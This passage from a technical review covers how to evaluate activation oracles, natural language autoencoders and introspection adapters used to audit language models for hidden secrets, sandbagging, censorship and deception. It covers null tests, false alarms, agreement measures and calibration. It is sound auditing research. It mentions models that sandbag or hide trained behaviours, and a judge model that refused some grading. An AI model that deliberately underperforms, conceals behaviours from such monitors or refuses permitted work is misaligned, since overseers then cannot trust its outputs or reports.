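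The answer "walk" is therefore much stronger evidence than "drive". Given activations from just before the model recommended walking, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 responses, or 63%. Dividing by 17%, its rate of "walk" answers on unrelated text, gives a weight of about 3.6. Six responses recommended driving, and the oracle answered "drive" for three of them when given activations from the recommendation itself. That is a lower rate than on unrelated text, so "drive" has a weight of about 0.6. Six responses are too few to show that "drive" is evidence against driving, but it clearly can't count as evidence for it.

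The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking from the start and occasionally switches to driving late. The null test rules out a general bias towards the word "walk" in the oracle. It doesn't rule out an effect of the topic, because none of the unrelated prompts was about a short trip on foot or by car. Nearby words influence this oracle. Where the surrounding text contained "walk" but not "drive", it answered "walk" 12 times out of 13. A stricter null input would be a passage that weighs walking against driving for a trip where the model favours neither.

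Jo partly addressed this by looking at passages that contained both words. The oracle answered mostly "walk" for 15 of 22 such responses, compared with one of the eight unrelated prompts. This comparison counts each response or prompt once, because several answers about the same text are not independent. With only eight unrelated prompts, the true share that lead mostly to "walk" could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The default answer is probably "drive", but it is uncertain how strong that default is.

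### Answers that need no activation

A default answer can show up without a separate null test if the oracle repeats it for inputs that call for different answers. Jakkli and colleagues gave a target model arithmetic problems, prevented it from writing out any reasoning, and asked the oracle to predict the result before the model wrote it. They gave the oracle activations from either the whole prompt or only the formatting tokens before the response. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8369.

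The researchers caution that the oracle might have a fixed bias towards certain numbers while still giving the right one a high probability, which they did not test rigorously. The ratio from the previous example would test this. If the probability of "138" rises when the activations come from the problem with that answer, the oracle has received some information about the answer, even though it outputs "10". If wrong answers of similar size also become more probable, the oracle has detected only the rough scale of the result. The target model may also not have computed the answer by that point.

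In an experiment with a Qwen model on politically sensitive topics, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle questions with and without injecting activations. The oracle revealed the censored information more readily without them. On the Falun Gong and Tiananmen prompts, the runs without activations were sometimes better.

The null runs show that the oracle's own knowledge was enough to produce the answers. Some of the questions also named the topic, for instance by asking whether the model was hiding information about organ harvesting. An auditor who had only the runs with activations might have concluded that the oracle was extracting concealed knowledge from the target model. The researchers suggest that oracle training partly undid the model's censorship, because it rewards answering all kinds of questions about hidden information.

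It is less clear why the activations sometimes made the answers worse. They may have carried the target model's tendency to evade the topic into the oracle, or injecting them may have disturbed the oracle's recall. With three prompts, the difference could also be chance. The activations did carry some information, since with them the oracle always distinguished sensitive topics from ordinary ones. The researchers call this a low bar, and the oracle could meet it just by recovering the topic from the prompt.

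### The same word in descriptions of different models

A natural language autoencoder receives no question, so its default answers come only from the verbalizer's training and fixed prompt. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* includes a null test for this case in its comparison of fine-tuned models. For each of 20 secret-word models, the experimenters subtracted the original model's activations from the secret-word model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. They then counted mentions of that model's secret word and of each of the other 19.

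The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each word. Mentions on the diagonal are correct, and mentions anywhere else are false alarms. Most false alarms were rare, but on Qwen2.5-7B the word "book" appeared for 40% of the activation differences from models with other secrets. "Song" was also common. Both words had looked like successes because their hit rates were high for the models that were hiding them.

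Part of the 40% comes from the counting rule. The verbalizer wrote four descriptions of each difference, and a mention in any of them counted. If the four were independent, a rate of 12% per description would produce 40%. Generating more descriptions therefore raises the false alarm rate along with the chance of finding the secret.

This test is informative because the null inputs closely match the real ones. All the models had similar fine-tuning, and all the vectors were differences, so neither the fine-tuning nor the subtraction can explain why one model's descriptions mention a word more often than another's. The experimenters recommend comparing descriptions across fine-tuned models before interpreting them. In a real audit, comparable models may not exist, in which case the auditor would have to train some with harmless secrets.

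Default answers also change with training, so each new version of an activation reader needs its own null test. The experimenters trained the autoencoder further, with a bonus whenever a description named the secret word. With the version they selected for Qwen2.5-7B, correct mentions on seven unseen models rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while most false alarm rates stayed below 2%. The verbalizer no longer tended to mention "leaf" for all seven models, but it began to mention "snow", which appeared in up to 12.6% of the descriptions of a model with a different secret word.

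With half the bonus, training failed in a way that would be slow to show up in measurements of accuracy on planted facts. After one pass through the data, nearly all descriptions at almost every token position used words about secrets, hints and guessing games, regardless of the input. These descriptions would be correct for any secret-word model, but they would also attribute a secret to a model that had none. Only a test on models without a secret would reveal this error.

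### False alarms from introspection adapters

A related method has the same weakness, even though it doesn't insert activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it has learned. They trained these weights on several hundred models, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. Because every model had such a behaviour, "nothing unusual" was never the right answer.

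Shenoy and colleagues describe the resulting false positive rate as high. When they attached the adapter to models without the behaviours it was trained on, it tended to report those behaviours anyway. This happened especially often with the original model, from which all the others were derived and which is the closest to a clean model in the study.

The adapter sometimes falsely reports sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. On two models that do sandbag, 33.0% of its responses claimed some form of it, compared with 15.8% on models with other hidden behaviours. A response is therefore about twice as likely to claim sandbagging when the model does sandbag. If one model in a hundred sandbags and the same rates apply, a single claim would be correct only about 2% of the time. Asking repeatedly and accepting any one positive answer raises the false alarm rate,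 because with ten independent responses, 82% of the models that don't sandbag would produce at least one claim.

Comparing rates over many responses works better, because a few hundred answers are enough to distinguish 33% from 16%. But the comparison depends on how much the rate varies between models that lack the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues warn that their baseline comes from a limited set, and they had no harmless fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as a control. The 15.8% therefore measures confusion between one hidden behaviour and another, and the rate on ordinary models could be higher or lower.

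Even the adapter's claims about real sandbaggers included default details. A typical claim was that the model would answer questions on current events incorrectly unless the user supplied a password. The passwords and the kinds of question came from the adapter's training examples and did not match what the two models do, so an auditor who took these details literally would look for a password that doesn't exist.

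### Training a reader to abstain

The most direct way to reduce such inventions is to add null inputs to the training data, with a correct answer such as "the activation doesn't show this". Null examples are easy to make by pairing a question about one text with activations from another. But if the null inputs are all random vectors, the oracle can learn to recognise noise and still invent answers about real text. If the informative examples all come from the original model, the oracle might learn to treat unfamiliar activations as empty. It would then abstain on fine-tuned models, the ones auditors most want to examine.

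Ordinary examples can also be difficult to label. An experimenter knows that a soup recipe contains no secret instruction, but doesn't know whether the activation at the end of a long conversation still holds a detail from the beginning. Training the oracle to abstain whenever the detail is hard to find would suppress some correct answers.

Shenoy and colleagues report an example of how caution can make an adapter miss real traits. When they added harmless role-playing models, such as a safety-minded medical expert, to the adapter's training set, reports of real misaligned traits in test models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. These examples did not teach the adapter to abstain, since each harmless model still had a behaviour to describe. The researchers suspect that so many similar examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour at all. They suggest using more kinds of model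 with fewer examples of each, or mixing harmful and harmless behaviours within each kind.

Penalties for wrong answers can also have side effects. In one version of the autoencoder training, the experimenters subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every wrong secret word in a description. Correct mentions rose quickly, reaching about 45% at some positions within 100 steps, and then declined. Late in training, the descriptions more often mentioned secrets and games in general terms. The experimenters suggest that this had become the safer strategy because vague descriptions are never penalized. A reward for abstaining would also have to discourage vague answers.

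Answering whether a model has a particular behaviour is a narrower skill that may be easier to train. Shenoy and colleagues also taught an adapter to do this, including cases where the right answer is no, and its accuracy exceeded 90%. Auditors would need the errors on absent behaviours reported separately, since these are the false alarms.

An auditor can also make an existing oracle abstain by discarding answers below a confidence threshold. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a false one costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. An answer with probability p of being correct is then worth keeping if p − c(1 − p) is above zero, or

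p > c/(1 + c)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a correct finding does good, the threshold is 80%. The rule needs a reliable value for p, and asking the oracle for one doesn't work. Torrielli and colleagues found that one oracle reported a confidence of 100 out of 100 on nearly every sample. The forced-choice probabilities were much more useful, and the most confident half of those answers was correct at least nine times out of ten on every oracle.

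However, all of those samples came from models with a secret word on the list. They don't show how confident the oracle would be about a model with no secret, and a strong default answer could pass the threshold every time. Torrielli and colleagues also varied the injection strength s from 0.5 to 1.5 to see whether stable answers were more often correct. This was true for three of the four oracles, but on Gemma-2-9B stability predicted correctness no better than chance. Including s = 0 would add the missing null test, because an answer that stays the same without the injection doesn't depend on the activation.

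## Agreement between answers, and when it signals correctness

An auditor can ask an activation oracle about the same activation several times and count how often the answers match. The answer "moon" seems more trustworthy if it comes up 18 times out of 20 than if it comes up four times. On planted words, more frequent answers are right more often. But an oracle also repeats its default answer, so agreement is evidence of correctness only if the answers match less often, or match on a different answer, when the input is null.

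### Four measures of agreement

There are two ways to collect several answers about one activation. Resampling repeats the same question while the oracle picks its tokens with some randomness. Paraphrasing changes the wording of the question, and if the oracle always picks its most likely token, any change in the answer comes from the wording. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same distinction for ordinary language models.

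Suppose the experimenter has n answers about one activation, and n(a) of them are the answer a. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two answers picked from the set match:

pairwise agreement = (sum of n(a) · (n(a) − 1) over all answers a) / (n(n − 1))

The top share is the proportion of answers that match the most common one:

top share = (largest n(a)) / n

In the test on New Zealand's currency, for example, an activation reader answered five wordings of the question. Its most common answer, given three times, was the fifty-cent coin, which is wrong. It named the dollar the other two times. Pairwise agreement is (3·2 + 2·1)/(5·4), or 40%, and the top share is 60%.

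Some researchers calculate pairwise agreement as the sum of squared shares, which gives 52% here because it includes pairs of an answer with itself. Including these pairs matters only when there are few answers.

The third measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. It compares two wordings over many activations. If P₀ is the share of activations that get the same answer under both wordings, and q₁(a) and q₂(a) are the shares of all activations that get the answer a under each, then

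Pₑ = sum of q₁(a) · q₂(a) over all answers a

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The fourth kind is logical agreement between the answers to a question and its negation. The experimenter asks "Is this response honest?" and "Is this response dishonest?", and counts the activations for which one answer is "Yes" and the other "No". An oracle that answers "No" to everything scores zero. The test needs a true negation, and "dishonest" may not be one, since a response that makes no claims might be neither honest nor dishonest.

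The oracle's scores can also be used to correct for a preference for "Yes" or "No", much as averaging over both orders corrects for a position bias. If m₁ is the score for the question and m₂ is the score for its negation, (m₁ − m₂)/2 cancels the preference and leaves the oracle's leaning towards "honest".

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes StateWitness, an activation reader that works similarly, scoring questions about deception by the margin between two forced choices. Neither method detects an oracle that always reaches the same conclusion. An oracle that treats every response as dishonest will answer "No" when asked whether a response is honest and "Yes" when asked whether it is dishonest, so its answers are consistent even when they are wrong.

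### Deciding which answers are the same

Before counting free-text answers, the experimenter has to decide which ones match. "Moon", "the moon" and "It's the moon" are the same answer, and counting them as three would make the oracle look inconsistent.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reduces each answer to the first of the 20 candidate words that appears in it or, if none does, to the answer's first word. This suits an oracle that mostly replies in single words. If the answers were full sentences, this method would count "The user is lying" and "The code has a bug" as the same answer, because both start with "The".

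For longer answers, a common approach is to group two answers if each implies the other. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to confirm that a paraphrased question means the same as the original. A small model trained to recognise implication has to find it in both directions. The same check could be used to group answers. It would keep "The model is hiding a password" separate from "The model is hiding something", because the first implies the second but not the reverse. If one direction were enough, vague answers would match almost anything and push agreement up.

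The model that groups the answers also makes mistakes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) therefore limits its study of consistency to multiple-choice questions. Researchers who need free-text answers can group a sample by hand and check how often the model's groups match theirs.

### Stable accuracy can hide changing answers

The earlier results on wording were about average scores, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from ordinary language models. Faghih and colleagues asked 13 of them questions from four benchmarks, using each question's original wording and several paraphrases. The models always picked their most likely token, so random sampling could not explain any differences between answers.

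Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, both with the original wordings and with a majority vote over all wordings. Yet the majority vote changed the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for 23% of the questions. Some of these changes were between incorrect and not attempted, which doesn't affect accuracy. Among the rest, about as many answers must have become correct as stopped being correct.

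Bad paraphrases can make a model look inconsistent. When Faghih and colleagues had a second, stronger model approve each paraphrase of a set of maths problems, the share of changed grades fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-Mini but stayed at about 13% for Llama-3 8B. Checking paraphrases therefore matters most for models that are already fairly consistent.

Two models can also have the same accuracy but very different consistency. Ganesh and colleagues tested models on the medical benchmark Med-HALT, changing only the order of the answer options. Two models both scored about 35%, with little variation across orderings, but Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 31%.

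Unlike the share of cases in which a result appears at least once, pairwise agreement doesn't rise with the number of versions tried, so it is the better measure for comparing studies.

Accuracy also sets a lower limit on consistency. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define paraphrastic consistency as the chance that two paraphrases of a problem are either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly:

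P = 1 − 2 · (average of θ(1 − θ) over all problems)

Here θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right. A model that gets every paraphrase right on 80% of problems and every paraphrase wrong on the rest has an accuracy of 80% and a P of 1. A model that gets 80% of the paraphrases right on every problem is also 80% accurate, but its P is 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the lowest possible P is about 0.905. An activation reader that is right 95% of the time on yes/no questions and agrees with itself 91% of the time is about as inconsistent as its accuracy allows.

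### An oracle that always answers "No"

An oracle's answers can agree perfectly even if they use no information from the activations. Suppose an experimenter has 100 activations, 50 from sycophantic responses and 50 from ordinary ones, and asks an oracle whether each came from a sycophantic response, using two wordings of the question. If all 200 answers are "No", pairwise agreement and top share are both 100%, but accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. Kappa is undefined, because P₀ and Pₑ are both 1 and its formula gives 0/0.

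Here are two more invented oracles for comparison. The second answers "Yes" for one sycophantic and one ordinary activation under each wording, but the pair is different each time. The third answers "Yes" for half the activations and changes its answer for four of them.

| Oracle | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
| "Yes" for 2 of 100 | 96% | 96.1% | −0.02 |
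| "Yes" for 50 of 100 | 96% | 50% | 0.92 |

The last two have the same raw agreement, but only the third agrees more than chance would predict. Its high kappa shows that its answers depend on the activations. Those answers could still be wrong, for instance if it answers "Yes" to every long response.

Software often replaces an undefined kappa with 0 or 1, or leaves it out of an average. Experimenters should report it as undefined and give the share of each answer, so that readers can see when an oracle always gave the same answer. The oracle's scores may still separate the cases, as they did for the Qwen oracles that tended to answer "No".

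Kappa can also fail in an audit where every activation has the same correct answer. If all 100 activations come from a model that is hiding the word "moon", a perfect oracle would answer "moon" every time, and kappa would again be undefined. Agreement between answers can't distinguish this oracle from one that answers "moon" whatever the activation is.

### Comparing agreement with null inputs

To tell them apart, the experimenter has to measure agreement on null inputs too, with the same questions, number of samples and amount of randomness, and compare the answers themselves as well as the agreement rates. If the oracle answers "password" in 90% of samples about a suspect model and in 85% of samples on null inputs, the high agreement is almost worthless as evidence. If it answers "moon" in 60% of samples about another model but almost never on null inputs, that is much better evidence,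 despite the lower agreement.

Answers can agree closely without relevant information. In Jo's null test, 79% of the answers about unrelated text were "drive". These answers came from different prompts, so they show the oracle's default answer rather than its consistency on a single activation. Still, an auditor who accepted any answer given more than 75% of the time would have accepted "drive".

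Comparing answers can expose errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors that the oracle repeats. Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models. They tested four uncertainty-based methods for detecting false answers, comparing each method's average scores for correct and incorrect answers from 16 models. On TruthfulQA, no method's scores showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups, though all four methods distinguished questions with consistent answers from questions with inconsistent ones.

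On Med-HALT, three of the four methods also separated correct from incorrect answers. Models' wrong answers vary much more on Med-HALT than on TruthfulQA, where models mostly repeat the same misconceptions. With only 16 models, a non-significant result doesn't prove that a method is useless. But the pattern suggests that agreement will be a better signal of correctness on tasks where an oracle's errors vary than on tasks where it strongly favors a default answer.

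### Keeping only answers with a consensus

In the secret-word task, errors seem scattered enough for agreement to help. Bauer and colleagues used this task to test a consensus filter, which keeps an answer only if the oracle repeats it often enough.

1. The oracle answers the same question about the same activations ten times, with some randomness.
2. The experimenter finds the most common answer.
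3. If at least eight of the ten answers agree, the experimenter keeps that answer. Otherwise the case counts as unanswered.

Without the filter, the oracle was right in 46.6% of cases. The filter kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were correct.

For every 1,000 cases, the filter keeps about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones. Without it, about 466 answers would be correct and 534 wrong. The filter therefore removes nearly all the errors, but also about 60% of the correct answers, so an auditor can't treat an unanswered case as a sign that the model has no secret. A lower threshold would keep more correct answers but also let through more errors.

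The 94.3% also applies only when every target model has a secret word. Suppose an auditor runs the filter on 1,000 cases, only 100 of which involve a model with a secret word. At the published rates, the filter would keep about 18 correct answers from those 100. If it also kept an answer in 2% of the other 900 cases, it would add 18 false answers, and about half of all the answers it kept would be wrong. The 2% is hypothetical, and an auditor would have to measure the real rate on models without a secret word.

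Much of the precision may come from words that are easy to identify, since accuracy differs widely between words. Reporting how many different words pass the filter would show whether it works across the whole set.

Bauer and colleagues also suggest using consensus to produce training data for an oracle. An experimenter would generate many natural language autoencoder descriptions of the same activation and turn the topics they share into questions and answers. But if the autoencoder has a default topic, that topic would appear in most of the descriptions and become a "correct" answer in the training data. Removing topics that are just as common in descriptions of null inputs would reduce this risk.

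### Five measures of confidence

A threshold is enough to filter answers, but an auditor may want to know how likely a particular answer is to be right. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting such a score, on four oracles and 20 secret words.

1. **Answer probability.** The oracle writes its most likely answer. The confidence is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer word.
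2. **Agreement.** The oracle answers 20 times with some randomness, and the confidence is the top share.
3. **Written number.** After answering, the oracle receives a second message asking how confident it is on a scale of 0 to 100. The activations are still injected while it replies.
4. **Scored labels.** The second message offers five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The experimenter computes the probability of each label instead of letting the oracle write one, and uses the probability of "very high" as the confidence.
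5. **Forced choice.** The confidence is the highest forced-choice score among the 20 candidate words.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and calculates

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0, but it may not help in deciding which answers to trust. For example, an oracle that is right 40% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 40% has an ECE of 0. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, with the confidence as the score and the correct answers as the positive cases.

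Each cell below gives the ECE (lower is better), then the AUROC (higher is better). The agreement method sampled from the oracle at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the oracle chooses tokens.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
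| Written number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Scored labels | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

Forced choice is more accurate, and it separates correct from wrong answers best on every oracle, but it needs the list of candidates. Its lead doesn't depend on the particular words. When the researchers drew 1,000 random sets from the 20 words, allowing repeats, forced choice had a higher AUROC than agreement every time.

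Without a list, agreement and answer probability rank the answers about equally well. Answer probability takes one generation instead of 20, so it is the more efficient choice for an auditor who only wants to know which answers to check first. Its values are harder to interpret as probabilities, partly because an oracle can word the same answer in many ways, and answer probability counts only one wording, while agreement adds them together.

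### Why the written number fails

The confidence number that the oracle writes carries almost no information about correctness. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right 21.7% of the time, so its ECE is 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC is below 0.5, so the oracle tended to report higher confidence when it was wrong. In one pair of samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle wrote 100% confidence for both a correct and an incorrect answer, while the agreement method gave the correct answer 75% and the incorrect one 10%.

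Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to express high confidence whether or not they are right. The scored labels support their explanation. "Very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample, so letting the oracle write its label would have been just as uninformative. But the probability of "very high" was usually larger for correct answers, so the label probabilities contain some information about the oracles' reliability that is missing from their answers when they are asked directly.

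Rescaling can hide this failure. Torrielli and colleagues used half of the samples to fit a logistic curve that converts each confidence into a probability, then tested it on the other half. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the written number fell from 0.579 to 0.009 because the curve gave nearly every answer a confidence close to the oracle's average accuracy. The written number was no better at identifying correct answers than before.

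Rescaling is more useful for answer probability, but the measured improvement depends on the test data. When the fitting and test halves shared the same secret words, the ECE on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.258 to 0.018. When the researchers fitted the curve on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE fell only from 0.172 to 0.128. On Qwen3.6-27B, the curve also worked well on new words, with an ECE of 0.030. The test on new words is more relevant because an auditor will usually be looking for something that was not among the planted facts.

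### Choosing the temperature

An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing the sampling temperature. At a low temperature, the oracle nearly always picks its most likely tokens, so the 20 answers match whether or not they are right. At a higher temperature, the answers start to vary when the most likely one is only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

On Gemma-2-9B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of agreement fell from 0.613 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.177 at 1.0 and 0.040 at 1.75, while accuracy fell only from 22% to 20%. If the oracle was overconfident throughout at the lowest temperature, the most common answer must have made up about 83% of its answers on average, almost four times the oracle's accuracy.

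The best temperature ranged from 1.0 on Qwen3-8B to 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B. Torrielli and colleagues propose choosing it with five planted words that the auditor knows.

1. The experimenter collects 20 answers per sample for the five words at each of several temperatures.
2. At each temperature, the experimenter calculates the average top share and the accuracy.
3. The experimenter chooses the temperature at which the two are closest.
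4. The oracle uses this temperature for all other words.

If the oracle is right on 40% of the labelled samples, for example, the rule picks the temperature at which the average top share is nearest to 40%. The researchers repeated this with 200 random choices of labelled words. On Gemma-3-27B, the average ECE on the remaining words was 0.124, compared with 0.135 at the default temperature of 1.0 and 0.117 at the best temperature. The gain is small, but this oracle had little room for improvement. Choosing the temperature well matters more on Gemma-2-9B, where the default is much further from the best temperature.

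The rule only matches averages, so a top share of 80% may not mean an 80% chance of being right. It also assumes that the labelled words resemble what the auditor is looking for. When no labelled words are available, Torrielli and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.0, because its worst ECE on the four oracles was lower than the worst for any other free-text method.

Small samples exaggerate confidence, because with three answers the top share can't be lower than 33%, even if all three differ. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.240 with three answers, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with 20. The AUROC changed much less, from 0.808 to 0.829. Ten answers are therefore nearly as good as 20 for this oracle, and even three give a reasonable ranking.

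### Paraphrases may behave differently

The consensus filter and the agreement method both use resampling. Neither shows whether an answer that stays the same after rewording is more likely to be correct, and results for one kind of agreement may not hold for the other. Faghih and colleagues describe the two as complementary and not directly comparable.

Resampling a single wording can't detect an error caused by that wording. Suppose an oracle always answers "fifty-cent coin" under two wordings of the currency question and always answers "dollar" under two others. An experimenter who samples the first wording 20 times will find 100% agreement on a wrong answer. If the experimenter instead divides the 20 samples equally among the four wordings, the agreement within each wording is still 100%, but only two of the six pairs of wordings agree.

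Evidence from ordinary language models gives some reason to think that agreement between answers can signal correctness. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) had three Llama-2 and Mistral models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions in ten wordings each. It took the model's most likely answer to each wording and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. The study reports much better calibration. The models received the questions as ordinary text, without injected activations.

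Oracles may do worse on paraphrased questions because some wordings hardly work at all. In Jo's experiment, the oracle often gave no answer to an open question that it could answer in closed form. Mixing such wordings with ones that work would lower agreement even when the oracle has the right information. If several wordings led to the same default answer, they would instead raise agreement on a wrong answer. An experimenter should therefore measure agreement on both real and null inputs, using only wordings that have passed a positive control.

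Part of this test might not require new answers. Torrielli and colleagues had each oracle answer three versions of the question about the same 2,000 sets of activations, but treated every version as a separate sample. Comparing the three answers for each set would show how often rewording changes them, and whether answers that match across all three versions are right more often than answers with the same top share under a single version.

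## False and vague claims in free descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question, so experimenters can't paraphrase the question or compare a single answer with a planted fact. One description may name the topic correctly, misquote the text, predict the next word and attribute a motive to the target model. Experimenters score each claim separately because marking the whole description right or wrong would lose most of this detail.

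Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned some of their verbalizers to answer questions, as activation oracles do. When they asked one of these oracles about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They found such inventions harder to recognise than those of an NLA, because the question gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around. An NLA isn't asked a question, but its prompt always asks for four or five snippets, however little the activation contains, so some of the detail it invents may be filler.

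### Scoring one claim at a time

Bazzani and Mossing measured the accuracy of NLA descriptions on 1,000 documents, about two thirds of them web pages and the rest chatbot conversations. They took one description from a random position in each document and scored it with Claude Opus 4.8.

1. The judge splits the description into claims that each state one thing.
2. It sorts the claims into those about the text so far, those about what comes next, and those that nobody can check.
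3. It compares each claim about the text with the text up to that position.
4. The experimenters calculate

claim accuracy = correct claims / (correct claims + incorrect claims)

using only the claims about the text. Claims about what comes next need a different check, because the target model may expect a word that the author did not write. The experimenter can have a model continue the text several times and compare the claim with those continuations.

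One of their documents announces a university event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize, and breaks off after the words "raise awareness of". The first three claims below paraphrase the NLA's description, and the last is invented to complete the example.

| Claim | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The text promotes a Korean language event | Text, theme | Correct |
| The event is at Loyola Chicago | Text, detail | Incorrect, since the prize points to Cornell |
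| Korean culture comes next | Continuation | Check against sampled continuations |
| The model wants to sound welcoming | Hidden state | Not scored |

Claim accuracy here is 50%, because only two claims count and one of them is true. This figure depends on how finely the judge splits the text. If the judge split the first claim into "the text announces an event" and "the event concerns the Korean language", accuracy would rise to 67% although the description had not changed. Two accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if the same judge split both sets of descriptions using the same instructions.

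Leaving out claims about hidden states keeps the measurement sound, but auditors often care most about these claims. An accuracy of 90% on claims about the text does not directly measure how reliable the descriptions are when they claim that the model is trying to deceive someone.

### What language-model judges get wrong

A judge can reject a true claim or accept a false one. If p is the real share of true claims, a is the share of true claims that the judge rejects, and b is the share of false claims that it accepts, the measured accuracy is

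m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With p = 60%, a = 5% and b = 20%, the measured accuracy is 65%. If the verbalizer then learned to word its false claims more convincingly, so that b rose to 40%, the measured accuracy would rise to 73% even though p stayed at 60%. The experimenter can estimate a and b by grading a sample of claims by hand.

Hand grading should include difficult cases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a judge of whether two descriptions had the same meaning. The judge labelled 97.5% of identical pairs as the same and 100% of heavily corrupted pairs as different. Such pairs are easy, so these figures do not show how well the judge handles a change of one word. The experiment needed the judge because another model, instructed to make one claim false, often substituted a near-synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits". The judge confirmed a change of meaning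 in only 48% of the model's rewrites.

Judges also tend to accept claims that are merely plausible. In one test by Bazzani and Mossing, the target model answers a mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning, and the judge decides whether the NLA description mentions a technique that the model could plausibly have used. A description can therefore pass by naming a technique the model didn't use. The test also counts a success if any of five descriptions passes, which makes success by lucky guessing more likely.

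Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, refused to grade about 4% of the descriptions in another of their tests, and a newer model graded those instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a narrow task, deciding whether a description indicates awareness of being evaluated. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. The main difficulty was separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe an exam-like format.

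### Themes, details and repetition

To study false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims from its descriptions and grade each for truth and specificity. They describe this judge as generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

The researchers report that the NLAs made false claims at a substantial rate. Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not mention.

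A theme is also easier to get right by chance, because many passages are historical texts but few mention a particular king or chronicle. The difference in accuracy may therefore be partly due to themes being easier to guess, rather than to the verbalizer detecting them well. To measure this, an experimenter could score each description against a randomly chosen text as well as its own. If a kind of claim is true of 80% of the right texts and 60% of random ones, it deserves much less trust than 80% accuracy would otherwise justify.

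The researchers also tested whether repetition is a sign that a claim is true. They generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim in the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, which supports the advice to look for recurring themes. But repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations encode nearly the same text and the verbalizer can make the same mistake at each of them. It can also repeat a default, such as the word "book", which kept appearing in descriptions of models that were hiding other words. A recurring claim is better evidence if it rarely appears in descriptions of unrelated text.

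The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage false claims, but it evidently doesn't remove them either. The model may still have improved somewhat if its descriptions became more specific over the same period, because specific claims are harder to get right. Plotting accuracy separately for themes and details over training would show whether this happened.

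### Identifying an activation without describing it

A retrieval test measures how well a description identifies the activation it came from. The reconstructor turns the description into a vector, and the experimenter checks which of many stored activations is closest to it. In an independently developed version of the method for Qwen3-8B, the closest of 1,000 candidates was the right one for 95.7% of descriptions, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

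The same system made plain mistakes about what it had identified. For a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described Sarah giving away marbles. This description is false, but it still leads to the right activation because few of the other 999 texts are likely to be about a girl giving away counted objects.

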